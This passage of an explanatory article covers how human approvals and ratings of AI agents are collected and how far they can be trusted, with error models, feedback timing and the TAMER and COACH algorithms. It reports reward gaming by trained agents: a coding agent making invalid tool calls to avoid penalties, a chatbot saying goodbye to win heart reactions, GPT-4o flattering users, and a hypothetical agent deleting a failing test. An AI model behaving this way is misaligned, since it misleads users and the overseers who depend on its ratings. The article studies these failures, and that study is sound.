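# Human approvals and ratings of AI agents: how they are collected, and how far they can be trusted

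## What it means to judge an agent by approval or by number

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions one after another to carry out a task, such as writing software, operating a phone, playing a video game or steering a robot. To judge an agent, a person watches it work or looks at what it produced, then accepts or rejects the behaviour or gives it a rating. Researchers were training simulated agents on such judgements by the early 2000s, and software companies now collect very large numbers of them from customers.

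Suppose users approve 85% of an agent's actions, and the designer wants to know whether the agent acts well 85% of the time. A thousand independent judgements are enough to estimate the approval rate to within about two percentage points, but that margin applies only to how often users approve. The share of good actions could be well above or well below 85%, and even a million more approvals would not show which, because some users may approve bad actions that look fine and others may reject good actions that they do not understand.

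According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single step, but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The two figures don't contradict each other, because judging a single step is different from judging a plan. But a designer who used either figure to measure how often the agent behaves well would need a reason for choosing it over the other.

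*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the field's vocabulary with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The picture on the screen is the agent's situation, and each movement of the game's character is an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, usually by giving every possible action a probability. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task. A rater, meaning any person who judges the agent, can respond to one action, such as the character jumping over a skull instead of running into it, or to a whole trajectory.

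A binary approval is a judgement with two possible values, such as good or bad, accept or reject, success or failure. A scalar rating is a number or grade on an ordered scale, such as 0 to 10. Both judge a single piece of behaviour against a standard. Researchers also often show a rater two behaviours and ask which is better. The answer ranks the two behaviours but doesn't show whether the better one is good. In the model of these choices that Zhang and colleagues present, the probability that a rater prefers one clip of behaviour to another depends only on the difference between their total values, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

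### A simple model of error

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start their account of measurement with a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors lean neither way, the average of many readings approaches the truth. With ratings of an agent the ruler is a person, and people differ in severity, so the equation needs one more term:

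rating = quality of the behaviour + the rater's personal offset + random error

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) apply an equation of this form to an agent that conducts job interviews by video. Their first term is the agent's state in a given fortnight, and the random error includes the difficulty of the particular interview. Two reviewers who scored interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

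Binary approvals fit the same scheme if we assume that each rater has a threshold. The rater forms an impression made up of the same three parts and approves when that impression exceeds the threshold. A lenient rater has a positive offset or, equivalently, a low threshold.

Noise is random error that varies from one judgement to the next. Averaging many independent judgements reduces it. If single ratings scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.2, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.02. Rater bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging one rater's judgements doesn't remove it. A rater who marks everything one point too high is still one point too high after 10,000 ratings. Hiring more raters helps only where their biases differ, because harsh and lenient raters then partly cancel out. A bias that all the raters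 share stays in the average, however many there are.

A rater's offset can also change over time, which is called drift. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of clumsy interviews, for example, may begin to forgive clumsiness. The average can also shift when different people do the rating, even if no individual's standard changes. In Zhang and Esposito's data, a stricter reviewer joined in late May, which hid most of the agent's improvement in the raw average. From 9 May to 10 August that average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, while the estimate that removes the reviewers' offsets rose by 0.48.

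Reliability is how closely judgements of the same behaviour agree, whether they come from one rater at different times or from different raters. Validity is how closely they track the quality that the designer cares about. *Measurement and Fairness*, following Quinn and colleagues, summarises these as "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. The division is a little less clean for a group of raters, because two people who are each perfectly consistent will still disagree if one always scores higher than the other.

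Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Suppose an agent tries to book 100 flights. It books the right flight 60 times, books the wrong date but reports success 25 times, and visibly fails 15 times. Three raters who read only the agent's closing messages all approve the same 85 attempts and reject the other 15. They agree perfectly and would give the same ratings a week later, but they approve 85% of the attempts when only 60% succeeded.

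Suppose a second group of raters opens every booking but gets one verdict in ten wrong at random. On average, each rater would reject 6 of the 60 good bookings and approve 4 of the 40 bad ones, for an approval rate of 58%. Two of these raters would agree on only about 82 attempts in 100, but each would be right on 90, compared with 75 for the raters who never disagreed. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) discusses agents tested on badly simulated users and describes results like the first group's as "a high-reliability measurement of the wrong thing". Agreement statistics are calculated from the verdicts alone, so even refined ones cannot expose an error that every rater makes.

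### Measuring an agent and training it

Designers can use approvals to measure an agent or to train it. When they only measure it, a mistake in the approvals produces a wrong number, and perhaps a bad decision about whether to release the agent, but does not change how the agent behaves. Training on approvals changes the agent's policy in whatever direction earns more approval.

The Tab model in the code editor Cursor, for example, suggests edits that a programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The average reward is therefore highest if the model shows a suggestion exactly when p exceeds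 25%.

But p is the chance that the programmer accepts the edit, which may differ from the chance that the edit is correct. If 40% of programmers would accept an edit with a hidden bug and only 20% would accept a correct but unfamiliar one, the buggy edit gets an average reward of 0.15 and the correct one gets -0.05. Training would then push the policy to show the buggy edit and withhold the correct one.

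In the error model, training raises the sum of quality and error, and the sum doesn't show which of the two has grown. Random error does comparatively little harm, mainly slowing learning and calling for more data. An offset that raised the rating of every possible action by the same amount would not change which action was rated best. The most harmful errors are those tied to something the agent can do more of. If raters add a point for a cheerful tone, an evaluation will slightly overstate a cheerful agent's quality, but training on those ratings will make the agent more cheerful as long as that raises its ratings.

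In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta studied the heart reactions that users of the company's chatbot can leave on a reply. They trained a second model to predict hearts, then used it both to evaluate the chatbot and to train it. The model did well at the narrow task of measuring reactions. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none directly optimised for hearts, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in live reactions.

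Then the team trained the chatbot to score well on the predictor. At the heaviest weighting they tried, heart reactions rose by 28%, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation closes warmly, and in the training data replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. This correlation was harmless while Meta was only comparing versions, but training the chatbot to earn hearts rewarded it for saying goodbye.

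Coding agents have learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the team at first discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because users could not mark down code it had not written. The team noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

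Catching the errors that an agent learns from approvals takes evidence other than those approvals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, for which the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to the training reward. The trial before release also used these marks among its measures, and its results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company blames a combination of changes, including the use of thumbs data. Still, the thumbs data in the trial was a poor check on the model because it shared the errors of the training reward.

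### From "highly rated" to "good"

A designer who reads quality off approvals or ratings is relying on an argument, usually without writing it down. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Raters can see what matters about the behaviour.
2. They apply a stable standard.
3. Their errors do not depend on which agent they judge.
4. The behaviour they judge is representative of what the agent does.
5. Therefore, an agent with higher ratings is a better agent.

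The conclusion compares two agents, or one agent's past and present behaviour. The designer in the opening case also wants to infer from 85% approval that 85% of the agent's behaviour is good. For that, the raters' standard must be set at the right level as well as stable, so that wrongly approved and wrongly rejected actions balance out. If every rater's scores are off by one point in the same direction, they can still be used to rank two agents, but not to establish how good either agent is.

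The need for raters to see what matters is easy to underrate because judging looks much easier than doing. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a trainer need not be an expert at performing the task and need only judge the agent's behaviour accurately. The raters who read only the flight agent's closing message could not have done so, whatever their expertise. A rating form also limits what raters can record. In the interview study, a kind of failure that the scoring rubric left out would have had no effect on any score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), using a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues, treats this kind of coverage as content validity.

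Stable reviewing standards matter most when ratings are used to measure trends. If only one of two reviewers grows more lenient, the widening gap between their ratings reveals it, but if both grow lenient together, Zhang and Esposito note, the result is indistinguishable from a change in the agent. They assume that this did not happen because neither the rubric nor the staff changed much.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate errors that depend on who is being measured with the heights people report on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so a comparison of the two groups is wrong, and more profiles would not correct it. The same can happen with agents. Suppose one agent has a true quality of 7 and another 6. If raters add a point to every score, the agents get 8 and 7, and their order doesn't change. If the weaker agent writes charming summaries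 of its work and raters add 2.5 points for those, it scores 8.5 and ranks first.

The actions people judge may not represent everything an agent does, even if nobody makes a mistake. Only about 0.1% of the replies in Meta's chatbot receive a heart, and those cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. The agent can also influence which of its actions people judge. After training, Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes at the same level of use, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the higher rate therefore came from withholding suggestions, which users then had no chance to accept or reject. That may be what programmers want, since Jackson and colleagues were trying to cut distracting suggestions.

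## How the judgements are collected

A designer collecting human judgements of an agent must first decide how much behaviour each judgement will cover, who will make it and when. Raters with identical opinions can produce quite different data depending on these choices.

### How much behaviour to judge

The smallest thing a person can usefully judge is a single action. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people train a simulated robot that moved one square through a small maze every 0.8 seconds. Trainers pressed one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). They were told that pressing faster made the feedback stronger, so they could express degrees of approval with only two keys.

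Trainers can label individual actions only if the actions are slow enough to tell apart. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, concluded from their own experience and from studies of reaction times that a trainer has time to label each action when it lasts several seconds, but not when the agent takes several actions per second. They did not measure where the limit lies. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, had people train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, in which it acted about 20 times a second. Trainers gave roughly one signal for every 25 actions. Most of those actions hardly affected the score, which depends on where the player stands, when the ball leaves and how it spins.

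Judging longer stretches of behaviour takes fewer judgements and lets the rater see what the actions led to. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have trained agents on comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds, with feedback amounting to as little as 1% of the agent's actions. But a judgement on a long stretch doesn't show which action was responsible for it. If a phone agent taps 30 times and makes a mistake on the twelfth tap, rejecting the attempt counts against all 30 taps, including the 11 correct ones before the mistake.

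A designer also can't tell from judgements of single steps how often whole attempts succeed. Suppose 97% of an agent's steps are good and its mistakes are independent. Only about 40% of its 30-step attempts will then be free of bad steps (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). The agent may recover from some mistakes, so its success rate could be higher, but the designer would have to look at finished attempts to find out.

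### Who judges, when and on what question

A rater who watches live can correct an agent while it is learning, but cannot rewatch the play before rating it. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed ratings from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three games, for 5 minutes in one and 10 minutes in each of the others, while giving a continuous rating between −1 and 1. Stretches of play that looked alike often received very different ratings. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, since a rater who at first rewards an agent for exploring may later penalise the same behaviour. That is plausible, but their evidence is a set of plots that group similar-looking clips and colour them by rating, and lapses of attention would produce the same pattern.

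Their remedy is to compare a person's ratings only with others from the same five seconds, assuming the person's standard doesn't change in that time. Ten consecutive ratings yield 45 pairs, and a pair counts as tied if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale.

Someone judging a recording can pause, replay and check how things turned out. But the agent gets its feedback later, and the rater misses what someone present would have noticed.

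Who the rater is also matters. Knox and Stone recruited their maze trainers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the trainers had nothing at stake in the robot's behaviour. A user has to live with the result and knows what the task was for, but is usually busy with something else. An expert may catch mistakes that the others would miss, but experts are scarce and expensive.

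In robotics, the raters are often the people who are easiest to find. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that used people's feedback to train robots. Ten were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. The few larger ones had not recruited the sort of people who would eventually work with the robots.

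Raters also need to know what they are judging. Knox and Stone told the maze trainers to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible, and let them decide how. One trainer could reward every step in the right direction, while another could reward only the robot's arrival at the water. These trainers would give the same step different marks even if they agreed on how well the robot was doing.

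A narrower question makes the answers easier to compare but limits what they cover. Coroiu and colleagues asked people about a robot moving around a workshop: "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" The correct answer would be yes even for a robot that kept its distance by standing idle in a corner.

### Delay in live feedback

Live feedback arrives late because a person has to notice what happened, form an opinion and press a button, and by then the agent may have started another action. Designers often assume a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used that range in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, where Knox taught a wheeled robot called Nexi with two buttons on a presentation remote.

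TAMER, a method that trains an agent to predict its trainer's feedback and choose the action with the best prediction, deals with this by dividing each signal among recent actions. The designer picks a probability distribution for the delay. Each action then receives a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to a moment within it:

share = probability that the delay lies between (signal time − end of action) and (signal time − start of action)

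In the maze experiments each action lasted about 0.8 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay in responding was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. Suppose a trainer presses the reward key 0.2 seconds into an action. If the delay was less than 0.2 seconds, the trainer was responding to the current action. If it was longer, the trainer was responding to the previous one. The shorter delays make up 0.05 seconds of the 0.25-second range, so the current action gets 20% of the credit and the previous action gets 80%. A reward of +1 therefore adds 0.2 to the current action's label and 0.8 to the previous action's label.

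Under the same assumption, a key press in the first 0.15 seconds of an action would credit only the previous action, and one after 0.4 seconds would credit only the current action. If a slower trainer always takes 0.6 seconds to respond, a key press 0.5 seconds into an action is meant for the previous action, but the current action gets all the reward. Because the trainer is late every time, the error is a bias, and it comes from the designer's assumption rather than the trainer's opinion.

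In some tasks, it makes sense to assume a much longer delay. Warnell and colleagues found that their bowling trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, so the feedback came two to four seconds after the throw or spin it was meant for. The team compared two assumptions about which actions the feedback referred to. The first used a distribution based on ordinary reaction times, with a mean of 0.56 seconds, which gives less than 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. The second spread the credit evenly from 0.28 to 4 seconds before the feedback, which gives those older actions slightly more than half. Agents trained under the second assumption played better, although only eight or nine people trained agents under each.

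*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a timing experiment with Deep TAMER as evidence that a small change in the assumed delay can have a great effect. But the change was not small, since one of the two distributions gives the decisive action credit and the other gives it none. The result better supports watching how trainers behave on a given task before choosing a distribution. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) also cautions that a mismatch between assumed and real delays can greatly affect performance, but concedes that nobody yet knows which correction works best or how crucial the problem is.

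A physical robot can also add a delay. Nexi took a moment to start moving visibly after each change of action, so a trainer could reward the action it still seemed to be doing when it had already begun another. Knox and colleagues made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, which gave the trainer visible movement to judge. Most of their failed sessions had another cause. Nexi was learning to move in relation to an object that the trainer carried, and when the tracking cameras lost the object, the robot kept using its last recorded position. The trainer could see the object's real position and judged Nexi's actions by it, although the robot did not have that information. The team added an alarm that sounded whenever tracking failed.

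### Logged choices and silence

Someone who presses a reward key means to judge the agent, but software can also record choices that people make for their own reasons and treat them as judgements. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and a programmer who accepts one of its suggestions is mainly trying to write code. For Composer, its coding agent, Cursor tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user follows up with a complaint. Jackson and colleagues also report that after one round of training, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

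Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have also looked for such signals in facial expressions, gestures and brain waves, and in cases where a person steps in to block a dangerous action.

Logging choices requires no extra effort from the rater, and no question wording could sway the answer. But each choice can have several causes. A programmer may accept a flawed suggestion because it is quicker to repair than to retype, or delete a good edit because the plan has changed, and an edit may survive for weeks because nobody has read it.

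Judgements are even harder to infer when the user does nothing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system for training a code-completion model on the choices of people using the coding assistant Continue. The software records an acceptance when the user presses Tab. If the user makes some other edit, or ten seconds pass, it records a rejection. It therefore records a rejection even when a programmer spends eleven seconds reading a suggestion carefully and then accepts it.

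How a designer counts silence can change the approval rate more than any plausible amount of random error. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions, dismiss 20 and don't respond to the other 50. The approval rate is 30% if the designer counts silence as rejection, 60% if the designer excludes the silent cases, and 80% if the designer counts silence as consent.

Knox and Stone have handled the same problem in live training in two ways. In their basic algorithm of 2009, the agent learned nothing from moments without feedback, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention or left, satisfied with the result. In the later maze experiments, the agent updated its predictions at every step, so silence counted as zero, halfway between reward and punishment.

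Each choice suits some trainers better than others. Loftin and colleagues, as described by Zhang and colleagues, found that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mostly punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, and some do very little of either. Silence from the first kind suggests a mistake, while silence from the second suggests a correct action. Counting silence as zero works tolerably for both, because zero is worse than a reward and better than a punishment. It works badly when a trainer looks away, because the learned values of good actions that had been rewarded then drift back towards zero. Ignoring silence avoids this, but if a trainer who never punishes accidentally rewards a wrong action, later silence will not correct the error.

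Designers can also tell people what their silence will mean. In an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues, as described by Zhang and colleagues, the instructions told trainers either that the agent would treat silence as approval or that it would treat it as disapproval. This changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the agents learned well only if their interpretation matched. Such instructions are harder to give to users of a commercial product, who may not know that anyone is recording their reactions.

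Researchers sometimes exclude people who give little feedback. Knox and Stone dropped anyone training an agent in a maze who gave fewer than two signals per 100 steps (about 80 seconds), because they regarded these people as not following the instructions. That is reasonable for paid participants with a single task. Among ordinary users, the same rule would exclude many who are content and many who have given up.

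### Asking for a judgement or waiting for one

A system can reduce the number of cases without a judgement by asking people for one. It may ask on a schedule or choose the cases from which it is likely to learn most. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that shows people the clips for which several learned models give the most divergent predictions of the person's preference. This makes good use of the rater's time, but clips chosen because preferences about them are hard to predict are not a representative sample of the agent's behaviour.

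Researchers have studied the quantity of judgements such systems collect more than the quality. Of the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight measured the amount of feedback, two its correctness and one its timing. The team therefore ran an experiment comparing people who gave feedback whenever they wished with people who gave it when prompted.

Participants in virtual-reality headsets stood at a workstation in a simulated workshop and sorted crates by colour. A humanoid robot brought the crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots on the way. It stopped automatically if it came within a metre of anyone. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could open the feedback window at any time, while for the other it appeared after every three crates the robot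 took to the belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards everyone completed questionnaires on how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

Forty-eight people finished the experiment, and the analysis covers 44 of them, 23 who chose their own moments and 21 who answered prompts.

| | When they wished | When prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
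| Share positive | 78% | 93% |

Prompting produced many more judgements, but nearly all the extra ones were approvals. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1.2 negative judgements per person in the group that chose when to give judgements, and 0.6 in the prompted group.

Those approvals were also less closely related to how safe people had felt. Among participants who chose their moments, each additional unit on the normalised safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. Among prompted participants, each unit raised the odds by only about 7%, which is indistinguishable from no relation. The two effects differed by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. It is therefore fairly certain that the relation was weaker among prompted participants, but unclear how much weaker.

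Among participants who could choose when to give feedback, those who felt less safe over the whole session gave a smaller share of thumbs-up. This doesn't show that their thumbs-down came at the robot's worst manoeuvres. Coroiu and colleagues tested that separately, by calculating how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each judgement. They estimated that as the danger to the participant rose, approval fell slightly in the prompted group and hardly changed in the group that chose its own times, but the interval for the difference includes zero. They interpret the result as a weak sign that freely given feedback was more sensitive to danger, although their estimates are in the opposite direction.

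Coroiu and colleagues also conclude that the extra judgements took no extra effort. They found no credible difference in mental workload or in time per judgement, but the interval for workload is wide enough to include a substantial difference in either direction.

The design may have exaggerated the gap between the groups. Each prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people were perhaps inclined to be pleased with it. The question's wording may also have discouraged complaints, because the robot always stopped in time and its distance was therefore literally "sufficient" even when it came uncomfortably near. People might have answered quite differently if they had been asked, immediately after a close pass, whether the robot had come too near.

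The analysis excludes four people who finished the session without giving any feedback. Leaving them out raises the average number of judgements in whichever group they belonged to, and removes the people whose silence is hardest to interpret. The participants were colleagues from the two sites of the German research institute that ran the study, not warehouse or factory workers.

Nobody trained the robot on these judgements, since ordinary navigation software steered it throughout. It is therefore still untested whether five judgements that people chose to give would teach a robot more than nine that it asked for. A designer who wanted to know how often the robot keeps its distance might still prefer the prompts, because they came at fixed intervals, while people volunteered feedback when something had caught their attention.

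## What a rater's approval refers to

Suppose a programmer presses the approval button when a coding agent runs the tests before editing a file. The programmer may mean that running the tests was the right action at that point, or, if the agent usually edits first, that it did better than usual. The engineers who train the agent might instead treat the approval as a reward that the agent should get as often as it can.

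The agent should learn differently under each reading. If approval is a reward to add up over time, the agent should look for the behaviour that brings the most approval over the whole task. If it is a verdict on the action, the agent should run the tests whenever it is in the same situation. If it is a remark that the agent has improved, the agent should run the tests more often than before, and the rater will praise it less once it always does. The button sends the same +1 in every case, so the designer of a learning algorithm has to assume one of these meanings.

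### The three meanings in mathematical form

Stating the difference exactly takes three quantities from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values in that situation, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. The advantage is the difference between them:

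A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If an action is worth 8 and the agent's usual behaviour in that situation is worth 6 on average, the action has an advantage of +2. For a better agent, whose usual behaviour is worth 9, the same action has an advantage of −1.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, write each meaning as a formula for the trainer's feedback f:

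- Reward: f = R(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s.
- Verdict: f = 1 if a is the action the trainer wants in situation s, and 0 otherwise.
- Improvement: f = A(s, a), the advantage over the agent's current policy.

Few people seem to intend their feedback as rewards that the learner should add up. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. Each dog made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Seventeen participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that kept the dog on the path, even one that took it away from the house. Most of these 17 had mentioned the house when asked about the task beforehand, so they probably understood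 it. Only one of the 39 gave feedback that would have suited a dog trying to collect as much reward as possible.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues ran a longer series of experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), and again found that people strongly tend to use feedback to signal what is correct. In some of these experiments, people taught a program that learned from them as they went. The one-move experiment could not have shown whether people praise improvement, because the dogs had no earlier behavior to improve on.

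### TAMER: approval as a verdict on the action

TAMER trains an agent to predict its trainer's feedback, and it relies on the trainer to judge each action with its consequences in mind. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) tested the method on Tetris, a video game in which falling shapes pile up and full rows disappear. The agent chose where each shape should land.

1. For every possible landing place, the agent works out how the board would change. It describes the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes.
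2. It multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is its prediction of the trainer's feedback.
3. It picks the place with the highest prediction.
4. If the trainer gives feedback, the agent subtracts its prediction from the actual signal to find its error.
5. It adjusts each weight by the step size × the error × the change in that number, and then places the next shape.

Suppose the agent predicts 0.4 for a move that removes a hole, and the trainer gives +1. The error is 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on holes changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × (−1) = −0.06, so the agent will predict slightly more approval for the next move that removes a hole.

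The agent never considers how much approval it might earn later. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't have to, because an attentive trainer has already looked ahead. A trainer who can see that a hole will cause trouble ten moves later punishes the move that creates it. If the agent did add up future approval, it could also get stuck repeating a loop of actions that earns praise.

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained the TAMER agent to play Tetris. By the third game, it was clearing about 66 rows on average. The fastest-learning of the self-taught programs that Knox and Stone compared it with needed 120 games to reach 50 rows. But TAMER improved little after the third game, while the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of rows per game after thousands of games.

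Knox and Stone already suspected that a trainer's feedback was a "moving target". They expected trainers to demand more as the agent improved, so they chose a learning method that gives recent feedback more weight. In 2009 they noted that they had not tested this idea experimentally. The Tetris trainers did give much less feedback after the third game, although the games lasted about as long as before. But they may have been tired or satisfied, since most of them stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not train the agent to play any better.

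### The virtual-dog experiment

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment that ruled out tiredness as an explanation. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Before starting, participants learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

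Each participant then watched three walks and responded to every step with a slider. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding (recorded as −50) through "do nothing" (0) to praise and treats (50). The dog was pre-programmed and did not learn from the responses. On the first two walks it behaved as the participant had been led to expect, and on the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings of the first step of the third walk, which was identical for everyone.

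| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. Ratings in the bad and alright groups differed by 28 points, somewhat more than the spread within either group. The bad group's ratings differed significantly from those of each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

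The simplest explanation for this result is that participants compared the step with what they had come to expect of the dog, and those expectations differed between groups. Random error explains why people in the same group disagreed, with some participants punishing the formerly bad dog, but it cannot explain the result because it would push ratings up as often as down in every group. Differences in how harsh the raters were could explain it only if harsher people happened to get the better dogs.

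The ratings fit this general idea better than they fit the advantage formula. For a dog that always takes the alright route, another alright step has an advantage of zero, but participants punished it. The formula also gives the lowest rating to a good dog that gets worse, but participants rated the alright dog lower on average. That difference may be due to chance, or people who have been told to train a dog may see a lack of progress as a fault in itself.

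Participants also knew that they were teaching, so someone might have given a struggling dog a treat to encourage it, even while knowing that its step was a detour. The experiment therefore shows that people's feedback changed, but not whether their opinion of the step changed too.

### How praise turns into criticism

A rater whose standard for a task never changes can praise a middling action and later criticize it, as in this made-up example. A coding agent faces a failing test. It can delete the test (worth 0), patch the symptom (worth 6) or fix the cause (worth 10). These values stay the same while the agent learns to choose better, and the rater reports the advantage exactly.

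| Stage | How often it deletes / patches / fixes | V | Rating for deleting | Rating for patching | Rating for fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.6 | −0.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| Middle | 10% / 80% / 10% | 5.8 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Late | 0% / 10% / 90% | 9.6 | −9.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

The rater's feedback on patching falls from +5.4 to −3.6, although the patch is just as good as before. Praise for the best action also shrinks, from +9.4 to +0.4, because the rater has come to expect it.

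At any one stage, the ratings still rank the three actions correctly because the rater subtracts the same V from each. Shah and colleagues argue that TAMER should therefore cope with such feedback if it can keep up with the changes. But combining ratings from different stages can mislead an agent. If it remembered the early +5.4 for patching and the late +0.4 for fixing, it would go back to patching.

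### COACH: approval as a sign of improvement

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on their finding, does not try to learn what each action is worth. It uses each piece of feedback to change the policy directly:

change in the policy's settings = step size × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

Positive feedback makes the action the agent has just taken more likely in that situation, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero leaves the policy alone. A large number produces a larger change than a small one. (In full, the direction is the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability, which corrects for the fact that the agent tries some actions more often than others.)

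Many reinforcement-learning programs use a rule of this form, but with an estimate of the advantage in place of COACH's human feedback. The estimate usually comes from a second model, called the critic. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the rule improves the policy until no small change would make it better.

Trainers cannot see an agent's policy, so they have to infer what it usually does from its behaviour. A second experiment by Ho and colleagues suggests that people can do this in a simple task. Over eight game days, 37 people trained one virtual dog whose moves were fixed in advance and gradually became less random. Participants' daily estimates of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its programmed performance. Their rewards for correct steps declined from the third day on but stayed positive, so they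 did not fully subtract the performance they had come to expect when giving rewards.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action 30 times a second. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned before.

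They then set up a case to show why. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it began to move. Because a single reward was less than the earlier burst, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, which fell below its estimate for moving forward. In COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

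The comparison favours COACH somewhat, because the only trainer was one of its inventors, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. TAMER would have done better with a trainer who rewarded every correct action equally.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft within 10 to 15 minutes. Their trainers could give only +1 or −1, so the feedback showed whether an action was better or worse than expected, but not by how much.

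### Fixed standards and more tolerant algorithms

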